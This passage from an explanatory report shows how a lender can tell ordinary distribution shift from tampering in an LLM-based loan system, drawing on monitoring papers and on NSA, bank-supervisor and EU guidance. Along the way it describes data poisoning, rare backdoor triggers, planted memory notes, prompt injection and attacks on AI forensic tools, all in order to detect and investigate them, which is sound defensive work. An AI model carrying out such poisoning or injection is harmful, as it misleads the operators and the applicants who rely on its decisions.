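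| Delayed events | How far processing lags behind | Cut off the most recent events and recalculate |
| Changed mapping | The source value and the result | Convert the old source values in the new way |
| Workflow update | The software version for each record | Recalculate the same share of cases with the new version |

They tested the combined method on twelve public datasets and three further prediction tasks, adding simulated faults to real differences between populations. By a count of the published averages, it had the lowest error in 27 of 30 comparisons. One task was to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a US online lender. When fields went missing, accuracy estimates that assumed no change were off by an average of 6.7 percentage points. Importance weighting reduced this error to 1.8 points, optimal transport to 1.6 and the combined method to 1.5. But the combined method was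 slightly worse than assuming no change at estimating the F1 score on the same loans, with an error of 0.034 compared with 0.029.

The tests can also show which fault to repair first. In a twelve-week simulation of the streaming service with five faults, one of the joins failed for many customers in week 6, but repairing it would have gained little. A changed payment mapping did more damage. In week 12, refreshing the stale activity data would have lowered the F1 score, because recall would have fallen more than precision rose.

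In the main experiments, the researchers introduced the faults themselves and gave the method a correct list of them, which a real operator would not have. In a test with four simultaneous faults, the error shrank as the method received more of the list. The researchers did not test what happens when an operator blames the wrong fault. In week 8 of the simulation, performance fell sharply as the churn rate nearly doubled from the week before, and the method missed the drop. The simulated faults had not caused it, and its cause remains unknown.

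### When someone alters the records

Leest and colleagues study accidental faults, so applying their argument to tampering is an inference. Altering records changes P(X*|X), just as a failed join does, but an attacker can choose a change that the logs do not cover.

Suppose a clerk raises the recorded income on 100 of the lender's 10,000 monthly applications. The logs show no fault in the pipeline, because every join succeeds, no field is missing and the software version is the same. An operator who trusts the logs would conclude that applicants now earn more. If the operator then used importance weighting, predicted repayment would improve even though the lender was approving worse loans.

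The clerk also doesn't pick applications at random. If 4% of applicants would default, a random fault in 100 applications would affect about four defaulters, while the clerk's 100 might include 60. So even if the lender knew that 1% of the incomes were false, reproducing the fault on a random 1% of its old cases would greatly underestimate the damage.

A more careful clerk could swap the incomes of two applicants, which would change both records but leave the overall distribution of incomes unchanged. A test of incomes alone would not detect the swap, although a comparison of income with occupation might.

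The lender needs a second source of information about X. It could confirm incomes with employers or the tax authority for a random sample of applications. If 1% of the incomes were false, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one false income. A mismatch would show that a record was wrong, but typing mistakes and dishonest applicants also produce wrong records, so the lender would still need the edit history to find out who, if anyone, changed it.

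### From customer records to an LLM's documents

The experiments used decision trees, linear models and small neural networks on tabular data. The argument about causes doesn't depend on the model type, so it also holds for an LLM that reads documents. For the plumber, X is the true state of her finances, and X* is the text that the lender's software assembles from her bank statements, the accountant's letter and the policy page. If incomes in these texts appear to fall, self-employed people may be earning less, or the software may be dropping the third bank statement.

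The lender can reproduce the fault much as before if it logs which documents, and which version of each, went into each input. It can remove the third statement from the same share of its reference set, run the model several times on each case to allow for random variation, and count the changed recommendations. It can reproduce an outdated policy page or a letter cut off halfway in the same way.

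Allowing for a change in the applicants is harder. Importance weighting requires the frequency of each input in both periods, and no two accountants' letters are the same. The lender could instead calculate weights from application form fields such as occupation and loan size, but these weights would ignore any change in what people write. Optimal transport requires a measure of distance between documents. If the lender used embeddings, a one-sentence prompt injection might barely change the distance, even if it reversed the recommendation.

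Leest and colleagues also keep the model fixed. A lender that rents its LLM can't assume the model stays the same, because the vendor may update it in the same week as the records change. The lender should use its fixed prompt set to check for an update before it attributes a change in recommendations to the records.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

The shop does not need to investigate every shift. In December its customers ask for gifts, and its recommendations may be just as good as they were in June. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, therefore monitor the loss, a score for each case that can be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. They call a shift harmful if

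average loss since monitoring began > normal loss + tolerance.

Measuring the loss takes correct answers, which are scarce. The method uses a few of them to correct a much larger number of guesses by another model. In its simplest form, the estimate is

loss on unchecked cases, by the other model's answers + (true loss on checked cases − loss on the same checked cases, by the other model's answers).

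Suppose another model disagrees with the lender's system on 18% of unchecked applications. Staff check 100 more applications at random and find that the system's recommendation was wrong on 12. The other model disagreed with the system on 20 of the same 100. The estimated error rate is 18% + (12% − 20%) = 10%. The term in brackets removes the other model's bias. If the other model tends to disagree where the system is wrong, the estimate also varies less by chance than the staff's 12%. The method can give the other model's judgments less weight when they are unreliable.

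An alarm sounds when a cautious low estimate of the current loss exceeds a cautious high estimate of the normal loss plus the tolerance. The calculation accounts for repeated checks, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit the operator sets in advance. The limit was 25% in most of the experiments. A bank might find that too high, but a lower limit would delay the alarms.

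In one experiment, a small LLM answered questions that became harder from step 200. Each step supplied one case with a correct answer and fifteen without. The average loss crossed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with step 530 for a monitor that used only the correct answers. With GPT-4.1 as the other model, it came at about step 450. The other model's guesses therefore helped modestly. A delay of 220 steps covers 3,520 cases, or about eleven days of the lender's applications.

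A long record of normal performance can delay the alarm further, because the monitor averages over the whole period. Suppose the error rate jumps from 5% to 15% and the tolerance is two percentage points. The true average crosses the limit 25 steps after the jump if there were 100 normal steps before it, and 250 steps after if there were 1,000.

The checked cases must also be a random sample of current cases. Loan repayment records cover only approved applicants, so staff reviews of randomly chosen applications are a better source.

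An alarm shows that the system has got worse, but not why. Tampering can also leave the loss below the limit that triggers the alarm. For example, if someone made the shop's assistant favour one of two equally good kettles, the loss would not rise.

Measuring how much the inputs have changed is no substitute for measuring the loss. *DriftGuard*, a paper on moderating online comments that shares its name with the memory study, compares the two. Between earlier and later comments on one platform, the overall distance in wording was 0.08, far below the alarm threshold of 0.30. Yet the share of comments that attacked people for their identity rose by 3.3 percentage points, and the share that were toxic but missed by the classifier rose by 1.2 points. When the researchers moved a classifier to a different collection of comments, the distance was 0.28, still below the threshold, while the share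 of missed toxic comments rose by 13 points. A lower threshold would have caught the second change, but the operator would have needed some toxicity labels to know where to set it.

### Attacked images and new photographs

Some attacks do leave a pattern in the inputs that ordinary changes lack. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. Its test compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones, using the numbers the classifier calculates for each image. The test measures how widely these numbers spread across the batch and how they change when the tester adds random noise to each image. Adversarial examples tend to lie near the boundary between two categories, so noise affects them differently from clean images.

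In one experiment, the researchers compared benign and adversarial batches of 50 images each. The benign batches came from CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs in the same ten categories as the training data. The adversarial batches contained photographs with small changes to their pixels. An adversarial batch almost always scored higher than a benign one on both measures, with an AUC of 0.9996 for the noise measure and 1.0000 for the spread.

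At the usual threshold, the two measures flagged all the adversarial batches but also 7.8% and 9.8% of the benign ones. When the researchers raised the threshold so that each measure flagged only 1% of the benign batches, both still flagged more than 99.5% of the adversarial ones.

This is consistent with the argument about churn. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the test responds to any difference from the reference set that its measures detect. The threshold worked because the benign shift was smaller than the adversarial one. Photographs from a different camera might differ from the reference set as much as the altered images did.

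Detection also became much harder when only a few images in a batch were altered. In batches of 1,000, the combined test detected the attack 96% of the time when 100 images were altered, 40% when 50 were, and 11% when 20 were. When the attack was designed to take the detector into account, the test flagged 45% of batches of 50 images that were all adversarial.

Text may not show a similar pattern, because someone who tampers with a document can write ordinary sentences, while the image attack makes tiny numerical changes that no photographer would make. A policy page with a limit of 35% reads as naturally as one with 40%, and the planted Gibble advertisements were more predictable to a language model than honest answers. A lender that rents its LLM would also usually have to use another model's embeddings, and the image experiments do not show whether those would reveal an attack on text.

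Comparing new inputs with earlier ones can miss poisoned training data, because the poisoning changes the model and can leave its later inputs untouched. Fraudulent claims from the garage that the insurer's insider protected look like any other claims, so the comparison would not expose them. A backdoor trigger alters the input, but perhaps in only one case in 100,000, far too few for a batch test to detect. The test also relies on numbers from the classifier. If the classifier has learned to treat the garage's frauds as honest, its numbers may make them look more like honest claims.

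## Whether a sudden change points to tampering

Comparing inputs often fails to separate tampering from ordinary change, so an operator may look at timing instead. The main official advice on timing is in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It is for organisations that use AI in daily work, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

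### What the agencies wrote

The agencies want operators to distinguish data drift (their other name for distribution shift) from poisoning attacks. If a system's performance changes slowly, they consider drift "more likely". If the change is "abrupt and dramatic in one or more dimensions", they consider it more likely that someone is trying to compromise the model, because attackers often want to alter its performance quickly and significantly.

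The agencies claim only that abrupt changes are more likely than gradual ones to come from an attack rather than drift. They don't estimate how much more likely, or define how fast a change must be to count as abrupt.

Their own list of causes of drift includes sudden changes that involve no attacker, which makes the rule harder to apply. One example is a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, which would change every distance overnight. A similar error could affect the lender, whose system prompt recommends refusal when repayments exceed 40% of monthly income. Suppose a payroll company starts sending fortnightly pay in the field for monthly pay. Recorded incomes fall by more than half, and an applicant who spends 20% of her income on repayments now appears to spend 43%. Approvals would collapse within a day, although nobody had tampered with the system.

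The rule also leaves out authorised changes to the model, prompt and serving software. A vendor's update is neither input drift nor an attack, but it may be the most common cause of sudden changes for a lender that rents its LLM.

### The case for the rule

There are still good reasons to use the rule. A lender's mix of applicants mostly changes over months, as people move house and change jobs. Someone who has broken into a system has a reason to act quickly, because each extra day is another chance of being discovered. A sudden change is also quick to spot, since a chart of approvals shows a sharp fall within days, while repayment results take a year. And a large, sudden fall can do a lot of damage before anyone finds the cause, so it is worth investigating early whether or not tampering caused it.

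The rule should work best for an operator that trains and hosts its own model, because that operator can know the date of every release. If approvals drop on a day with no release, no prompt edit and no fault in the logs, most of the usual innocent explanations are ruled out, and tampering deserves serious attention. The lender can't rule out a model change by itself, because its vendor may have made one without notice.

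### Empty shelves in March 2020

Customers and markets can also change suddenly. Instacart, a US grocery delivery company, used machine learning to predict which products its shoppers would find in each store. When the pandemic set off panic buying in mid-March 2020, the company's measure of the predictions' accuracy fell from 93% to 61%, and its engineers had to retrain the model, Fortune reported that June.

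The sudden fall of 32 percentage points was a concept shift, because the same product in the same store had become much less likely to be on the shelf. Replaying stored cases would have shown that the model still gave its old answers, which would have ruled out a change to the model but not falsified stock records. To rule those out, someone would have had to compare the records with the shelves.

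It helped Instacart's engineers that everybody knew about the pandemic. A smaller shock, such as a factory closing in one town, could change one group of a lender's applications just as suddenly without anyone at the lender hearing about the shock.

### The cases side by side

The first four cases in this table had no attacker. Tampering caused the others, although xAI attributed one of the three Grok incidents to a faulty update.

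| Cause | Layer | Onset | Who is affected | Test that can reveal it | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted Claude requests | Serving software | Slight, then a jump after 24 days | Some conversations | Same cases through the API and Bedrock | Sabotage that causes random errors |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash replaces its preview version | Model | Abrupt | All users of the agent | Shuffled listings, old model against new | A planted brand preference |
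| Failed join | Input records | Abrupt | Customers whose records find no match | Log of each join | Deleted records, or less active customers |
| Pandemic shortages | None | Abrupt | Buyers of scarce goods | Replay and a shelf check | Falsified stock records |
| Edited Grok prompts | System prompt | Abrupt | Users of Grok on X | Change records | A faulty update |
| Notes planted by summary buttons | Memory | One customer at a time | People who clicked | Memory on and off | A preference the customer really stated |
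| Gibble advertising | Fine-tuning data | Abrupt, when the new model goes live | All customers, or one task | Counts of names over many answers | A company founded since the last training |
| Refusals aimed at one group | Fine-tuning data | Abrupt, when the new model goes live | That group | Refusal rates by group | A vendor's stricter safety settings |
| Fraud labels flipped for one garage | Training labels | Abrupt, at the next retraining | That garage's claims | Recall by garage, with labels from case files | A faulty data import |
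| Bad examples added before each retraining | Training data | Slow for ten rounds, then steep | All cases | Comparison with a fixed older model | Drift |
| Rare trigger | Model weights | None visible | Cases with the trigger | Rerunning a missed fraud without each phrase | An ordinary missed fraud |

All four cases without an attacker include an abrupt change. Among the tampering cases, four start abruptly, but the planted notes, the repeated poisoning and the rare trigger don't. Researchers and companies happened to study or invent these cases, so the counts don't show how often each kind occurs. They do show that it isn't safe to infer tampering from a sudden change alone, or to rule it out only because there wasn't one.

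In the three abrupt cases that involve training, the change is sudden because of the release schedule. An insider could change a few labels a week for a year, and the lender would see the whole effect on the day the retrained model went live. An abrupt change in the outputs therefore shows when a fault reached customers, which may be long after someone caused it.

The column on who is affected is more useful than the one on onset. The flipped labels, the planted notes and the Gibble advertising each benefited a particular company, while the misrouting and the shortages favoured nobody in particular. The last column shows that who is affected can also be a misleading clue.

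### How much weight onset deserves

The value of onset as evidence depends on how often each kind of cause starts abruptly:

odds of tampering after seeing an abrupt change = odds before × (share of tampering that starts abruptly ÷ share of innocent changes that start abruptly)

Suppose a lender investigates 100 changes over several years, and five of them are tampering. Under conditions like those the agencies describe, four of the five tampering cases might start abruptly, compared with 19 of the 95 innocent changes. Four of the 23 abrupt changes, or 17%, would then be tampering, so an abrupt start would more than triple the probability of tampering from 5%.

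A lender that rents its model sees many sudden changes caused by updates and bugs. If five of 100 changes are tampering, and three of those five and 57 of the other 95 start suddenly, then three of the 60 sudden changes are tampering. That is 5%, the same share as among all 100 changes, so a sudden start doesn't make tampering more likely in this example. Two of the 40 gradual changes are also tampering, and a lender that dismissed gradual changes would miss both.

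Dated records help much more. If the lender can trace 50 of the 57 innocent abrupt changes to a vendor's release, a logged fault or an approved edit, only ten abrupt changes remain unexplained, and three of those are tampering. This assumes the lender doesn't mistake any tampering for an innocent change. A lender that checks only whether the dates match could easily miss an attacker who acts on the day of a vendor's release.

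Judging by these invented figures, an abrupt start is a reason to investigate quickly and a good guide to which records to search. But it should barely change the lender's estimate of whether anyone acted deliberately until the lender has checked those records. For the falling approval rate, the standard error for three days of decisions is about 1.5 percentage points. A sudden fall of seven points would therefore stand out within those three days, and the lender would have only a few days of change records to read.

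The way an operator charts its data can also make a sudden change look gradual, or a gradual change look sudden. If a lender's approval rate drops from 62% to 55% on 1 June, a 30-day moving average is still 61.8% that evening and 60.4% after a week, and it doesn't reach 55% until 30 June. Monthly totals have the opposite effect, because they show a decline over the last weeks of one month as a step between two months. The operator should check the daily figures before describing a change as sudden or gradual.

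Mistaking tampering for drift can make the tampering worse. The NSA and its partners recommend regular retraining on recent data to correct drift. If the slow decline came from someone adding bad examples to that data, each retraining would train the model on more of them.

Other advice in the same guide is more useful for finding the cause. The agencies recommend an append-only record of changes to data, in which nobody can delete or rewrite an earlier entry. They also recommend that whoever revises a data set sign the revision cryptographically. If the insurer's archive had such a record, it would show who changed the garage's labels and when, even if the damage appeared slowly. It would not show why, and an insider with permission to edit labels could sign a false one, but investigators would still have a name and a date to start from.

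### What US bank supervisors ask for

Supervisors mostly ask banks for monitoring and records. In April 2026, the US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, the guidance that had shaped how banks manage their models since 2011. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

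SR 26-2 covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them under their own risk management. The guidance therefore covers a conventional credit scorecard but not an LLM that reads a lender's applications.

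For a scorecard, the agencies describe these checks as sound practice:

- Validation, normally before first use, examines the model's design, assumptions and data.
- Outcomes analysis compares predictions with results, such as predicted defaults with actual ones.
- Ongoing monitoring asks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets change.
- People with enough expertise, independence and standing to force a change review the model critically.

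Banks should apply the same principles to a vendor's model, even if the vendor withholds its code and data. When errors stay outside the limits a bank has set, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

The changes listed under monitoring are all ordinary business changes, and the remedies suit them better than they suit tampering. For example, if someone had poisoned a scorecard to favour one broker, recalibrating it could bring the average default rate back into line but leave the broker's advantage in place.

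According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the new guidance with the earlier version, the new one drops the detailed discussions of early warning metrics, code verification, benchmarking and override analysis, which examines how often staff overrule a model. A bank looking for tampering would want to use all four methods. For example, a rise in overrides for one broker's applications could be the first sign that the model has begun to favour that broker.

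SR 26-2 is also not binding. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

### The missing request for information and the new examiner frameworks

When the agencies excluded generative AI from the new guidance, they promised to issue a joint request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI, "in the near future", according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as planned. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* covers a different request, which the FDIC issued alone about its technology examinations.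 The joint request does not seem to have appeared by mid-November 2026.

The OCC has meanwhile acted on its own, publishing a framework for its examiners on 4 November 2026. It is titled *Super Intelligence*, the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence. The framework (OCC, 2026) applies mainly to generative and agentic systems and covers uses including credit decisions and fraud detection. Under the framework, the strictness of a bank's controls should depend on the harm a system could do, regardless of its technical sophistication.

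According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that a single validation may not be enough when updates, prompts or third parties can change a system's behaviour. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that the OCC names prompt injection and the poisoning of data and models as threats. It lists keeping records good enough to reconstruct significant AI actions among the steps banks should consider.

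Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes four example risk tiers, with real-time credit decisions in the highest and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. The lender's system would probably fall in the second tier, because staff confirm most of its recommendations. If staff began approving recommendations without reading them, the system would be closer to the highest tier. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) says that a bank generally remains accountable when a supplier's product contains another company's model. The law firm's own recommendation is that banks monitor such models for drift and changes.

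The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The rules on vendors are also unsettled. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* describes a proposal under which banks would match their monitoring of each supplier to its assessed risk, with comments due by 16 November 2026.

State agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, and their umbrella group published its own framework in September 2026. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* reports that examiners may ask even a bank that claims to use no AI for its vendor list and records of recent platform changes, since a vendor may have added AI in a routine update. Those records would also help a bank decide whether a sudden change in its outputs has an innocent explanation.

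Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), based on unnamed sources, reports that US regulators want to know whether banks can track and audit the decisions of AI agents. It also reports that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

### Monitoring duties in the EU and the UK

The EU's AI Act, which is binding, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. The duties for high-risk credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027. The provider, which develops the system or puts it into service under its own name, must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Where appropriate, it must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data or models.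 The deployer, which uses the system, must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A lender that built its own loan system on a rented LLM would probably be both provider and deployer.

Banks can meet the deployer's monitoring duty by following existing financial governance rules, so the Act may change less for them than for other firms. The minimum period for keeping logs is short for investigating tampering, because full repayment results take a year. Banks must keep these logs with their other regulatory records, which may mean keeping them longer, but a lender would do well to keep them for at least a year.

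The UK has no comparable AI statute. Its National Cyber Security Centre co-wrote the 2025 guide, so the advice about abrupt changes is also UK guidance. For banks, the main document on models is the Bank of England's supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024 for banks permitted to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its definition of a model allows for qualitative inputs and outputs, so it could cover an LLM that reads loan applications. The statement also asks banks to monitor performance and verify that a model's inputs, calculations and outputs work as intended. Verification could expose a swapped policy page or an altered decision rule even if approvals had not visibly changed.

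## Tracing a lender's falling approval rate to its cause

This investigation and its figures are invented. In May the lender approved 62% of 10,000 applications, and in June it approved 55%. The PSI of 0.020 was too low to trigger an alert, but the fall exceeded the lender's own three-point limit, so the lender began looking for the cause. The vendor had announced no update, and the lender's software team had released nothing since April.

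### Running each month's applications through each month's system

The lender had kept a complete copy of its May system, so it could run both months' applications through both systems. These were the approval rates:

| | May's system | June's system |
|---|---|---|
| May's applications | 62% | 56% |
| June's applications | 61% | 55% |

The approval rate fell by seven percentage points from May to June. The change of system lowered it by six points, whichever month's applications were used, and the change in applicants lowered it by one point under either system.

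The six-point gap is much more certain than the one-point gap. Both systems read the same applications, so differences between applicants cannot explain the six-point gap. The 62% and 61% come from different applicants, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points, so the applicant pool may not have changed.

A replay like this is easy to get wrong. The software has to give the model each application's original date, because otherwise bank statements from April may look out of date and lead to refusals. It also has to remove any memory entry that records how the same application turned out. Even a careful replay would miss a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the stored applications.

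*Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing, 2022) studies the same question for a single person, whose credit score might rise because the bank installed a new model or because she became richer. The method also compares old and new inputs under old and new systems. It assumes that a system always gives the same output for the same input. An LLM may not, so the lender has to compare average outputs instead.

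### When the parts do not add up

Breaking down May's applicants by occupation narrows the search. Self-employed people made up 20% of them. May's system approved 50% of this group, and June's approves 20%. Both systems approve 65% of May's other applicants.

The two effects add up in the first table because self-employed people also made up 20% of June's applicants. If their share had doubled to 40%, with nothing else different about the applicants, the rates would have been:

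| | May's system | June's system |
|---|---|---|
| May's applications | 62% | 56% |
| June's applications | 59% | 47% |

The new system now costs six points among May's applicants but 12 among June's, because June has twice as many of the people it affects. The total fall is 15 points, and the lender could divide it in several ways:

| Method | System | Applicants | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
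| Change the applicants first, then the system | 12 | 3 | |
| Change the system first, then the applicants | 6 | 9 | |
| Average the two orders | 9 | 6 | |
| Count the joint effect separately | 6 | 3 | 6 |

The first row follows the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition as *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) defines it. Economists have long used such decompositions to study pay gaps. Budhathoki and colleagues average the results from the two orders, because choosing one order would be arbitrary.

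Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, prefers to count the joint effect separately. With the rates in the table, the joint effect is

47 − 56 − 59 + 62 = −6.

If the joint effect were zero, as in the lender's actual figures, every method would give the same answer. Naszodi compares the joint effect to a cup of instant coffee, which takes both powder and water, so it makes no sense to give either one all the credit. The choice of method can matter a great deal. In her census data on Romanian couples, the joint effect was about as large as the effect of changing preferences and had the opposite sign, so adding the two together made the change in preferences look negligible.

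The 12-point figure is probably the most useful one for the lender, because it measures what a repair would achieve now. Restoring May's system would raise the approval rate for June's applicants from 47% to 59%.

### Restoring one layer at a time

The actual six-point effect could come from the model version, the system prompt, the retrieved documents, the memory or the serving settings. To find out which, the lender runs 2,000 of June's applications through June's system, then repeats the run five times, each time restoring a different one of these components to its May version.

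| Layer restored | Approved | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,100 | 55.0% |
| Model version | 1,104 | 55.2% |
| System prompt | 1,095 | 54.8% |
| Retrieved documents | 1,220 | 61.0% |
| Memory | 1,098 | 54.9% |
| Serving settings | 1,102 | 55.1% |

If two runs of an unchanged system disagree on about 80 of the 2,000 applications, their approval totals typically differ by √80, or about nine. Restoring the documents adds 120 approvals, while restoring any other layer changes the total by no more than five.

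Like removing memory entries one at a time, this procedure can fail when the same stricter rule is in two places, such as the policy page and the prompt. The lender should therefore also start from May's system and add one June layer at a time, so that either altered layer would lower approvals by itself. If the fall required both alterations together, adding them one at a time would miss it, but restoring either one would bring approvals back.

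Changes can also offset each other. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) replaces the parts of a process one at a time and notes that a replacement's contribution can be negative. For example, a new model might raise approvals by three points while an altered document lowers them by nine. Restoring the old model would then increase the fall from six points to nine, even though the new model didn't cause it.

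*A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) describes a more thorough method, which averages each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be replaced. Five layers have 32 combinations of old and new versions, so the lender would need 64,000 runs to test its 2,000 applications. It can skip this here because adding June's documents to May's system lowers the approval rate by six points, and restoring May's documents to June's system raises it by the same amount.

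### The altered policy page

The document store holds 1,240 files. At the end of May the lender recorded a cryptographic hash of each one, a checksum that nobody can practically forge. The lender compares these with June's hashes and finds nine changed files and three new ones. An employee can read all twelve. If there were hundreds, the lender could restore half of them, see whether approvals recovered, and keep halving the group that contains the cause. That would reduce 500 files to one in about nine rounds, provided only one file was responsible.

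The cause is a change to the policy page on self-employed applicants, which required 12 months in business in May and 36 in June. The plumber has been in business for two years, so she no longer meets the requirement.

An ordinary text comparison is safer for this step than asking an LLM to review the files, because an instruction planted in a document could mislead the LLM. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) cautions that attackers can also target AI-based forensic tools.

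### Who changed 12 to 36

Replay has now located the altered text, but it can't show why the text changed. At least three histories would have produced the same page:

- The credit committee voted for 36 months after losses on new businesses, and nobody told the monitoring team.
- An employee pasted in the limit for business loans by mistake.
- Someone changed the limit on purpose, without permission, to drive self-employed applicants to a rival lender.

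Only the last is tampering, and distinguishing the three requires records of where the text came from and who had access to it.

The document store's history shows that the edit came from a product manager's account at 21:40 on 31 May. The change records contain no approval, and the credit committee confirms that it never discussed the limit. The edit could still have been a mistake, so the security team checks the login records. They show that someone reset the manager's password an hour before the edit and logged in from a device she had never used. She was on holiday and says she changed nothing. The lender concludes that someone probably tampered with the page through a stolen account, but it does not know who did it or why.

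Without the login records, the lender might have blamed the manager. Signed edits would have helped, but a thief who had also stolen her signing key could have signed this edit. Requiring a second signature from the credit committee would have been safer. For training data, the NSA and its partners recommend checking a database's certificate before each training run and aborting the run if the check fails. The lender could add a similar check to its software so that it loads only policy pages with both signatures.

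### What the lender had to store beforehand

The investigation depended on records that the lender had kept since before the fall:

- **Versions:** dated copies of the prompt, documents, memory, code and settings, and the exact version of the model.
- **Hashes:** one for each copy, kept out of the editors' reach. A hash can reveal an edit but can't restore the old text, so the lender needs the copies as well.
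- **Inputs:** each application as the model received it, with the retrieved documents, the memory entries and the date.
- **Outputs:** the model's full answer as well as the final decision. CoSAI recommends preserving the raw answer because investigators can't rely on regenerating it.
- **Edits and access:** who changed what, when, from which device and with whose approval.
- **A protected reference set:** replay shows that June's system decides differently, and the reference set shows whether its decisions are worse.

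AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* similarly recommends keeping versions of both training data and models, recording who changed the data, and comparing each new model with earlier ones on the same test set. The altered policy page never entered the training data, so a lender that applied this advice only to training would have missed the change.

Many systems log only the user's request and the final answer. According to the AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), published in Japan, such logs make it hard to tell whether an error came from contaminated documents, an external service or the model itself.

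Keeping everything creates a privacy problem, because loan applications contain bank statements and other personal data. Microsoft notes that the usual privacy defaults, such as minimal logging and short retention, also reduce the evidence available after an incident, and it advises organisations to settle this conflict in advance. A lender could compromise by keeping full records for a random 2,000 applications a month and only version numbers and hashes for the rest. A sample of that size was enough to find the altered layer, but it could easily leave out the one customer whose stored memory someone had altered.

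### When the vendor has retired the old model

A lender that rents its model can't store it. If the vendor had withdrawn May's model before the investigation, nobody could have run June's applications through it. The lender could still have restored its old prompt and documents, but only with the new model.

Saved answers would partly make up for the loss of the old model. The lender could run May's applications through the new model with May's prompt, documents, memory and settings, then compare the results with the decisions saved in May. The difference would show the new model's effect on May's applicants. The lender still could not see how the old model would have treated June's applicants, or test the old model with new paired applications or a suspected trigger.

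The missing comparison could lead the lender to the wrong conclusion. In the version of the example where the share of self-employed applicants doubled, suppose the new model alone had caused the harsher decisions. Without the old model, the lender would know only three of the four approval rates: 62%, 56% and 47%. It could attribute six points of the fall to the system and nine to the applicants, but it would not know that the old system would have approved 59% of June's applicants. Most of the fall would appear to come from the applicants, although keeping the old model would have prevented 12 of the 15 points.

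Before the vendor withdraws a model, the lender should therefore run its reference set through that model several times and save every answer. The repeated runs also show how much the model's answers varied by chance.

The vendor may have useful records of its own but be unable to share them. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that activity logs can contain personal data that companies cannot legally disclose without consent. A lender that wants access to such records should negotiate it before signing the contract.

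### How likely tampering is after a positive test

Few alerts lead to evidence as clear as a stolen account. Usually, the lender must decide how seriously to take a suspicious sign, and that depends on the share of its alerts that tampering causes.

Suppose that 1% of alerts involve tampering. A test for tampering catches 90% of these cases and has a 5% false alarm rate. Out of 10,000 alerts, the results would be:

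| | Tampering | No tampering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Test negative | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Only 90 of the 585 positive results involve tampering, so an alert that tests positive has about a 15% chance of being a real case. The test is fairly accurate, but innocent alerts are 99 times as common as those caused by tampering, so even the small share of innocent alerts that test positive outnumbers the real cases.

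The false alarm rate matters more here than the catch rate. If the test caught every case of tampering, the chance that a positive result means tampering would rise only from 15% to 17%, while halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 27%. The 1% share of alerts that involve tampering is just as important and much harder to know. If that share were 5%, the same positive result would mean a 49% chance of tampering. The lender can start to estimate its own share by recording the cause of every alert it investigates, though its count will never be complete because some tampering goes unrecognised.

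A second sign can change the chance of tampering considerably. Suppose it has the same catch and false alarm rates as the first, and that for any given cause, the result of one sign doesn't affect the chance of seeing the other. Of the 90 tampering cases that tested positive, 81 would also show the second sign, compared with about 25 of the 495 innocent ones. The chance of tampering would be 81/(81 + 25), or about 77%. If the second sign were absent, the chance would fall to about 2%.

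Signs are rarely independent, because one innocent event can produce several of them. A legitimate new policy for self-employed applicants would lower their approval rate, change a document's hash and prompt more complaints, all in the same week. If 60% of the innocent alerts with the first sign also showed the second, 297 innocent alerts would show both, along with the 81 cases of tampering. The chance of tampering would then be 21%, only a little higher than the 15% from the first sign alone.

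The best second sign of tampering is one that the most likely innocent explanation would not produce. For example, a new credit policy could lower the approval rate, but it would not itself cause a login from an unfamiliar device. The login isn't completely independent of the policy change, though, because an employee rushing to finish the update might use a borrowed laptop.

### Whether to contain the problem or wait

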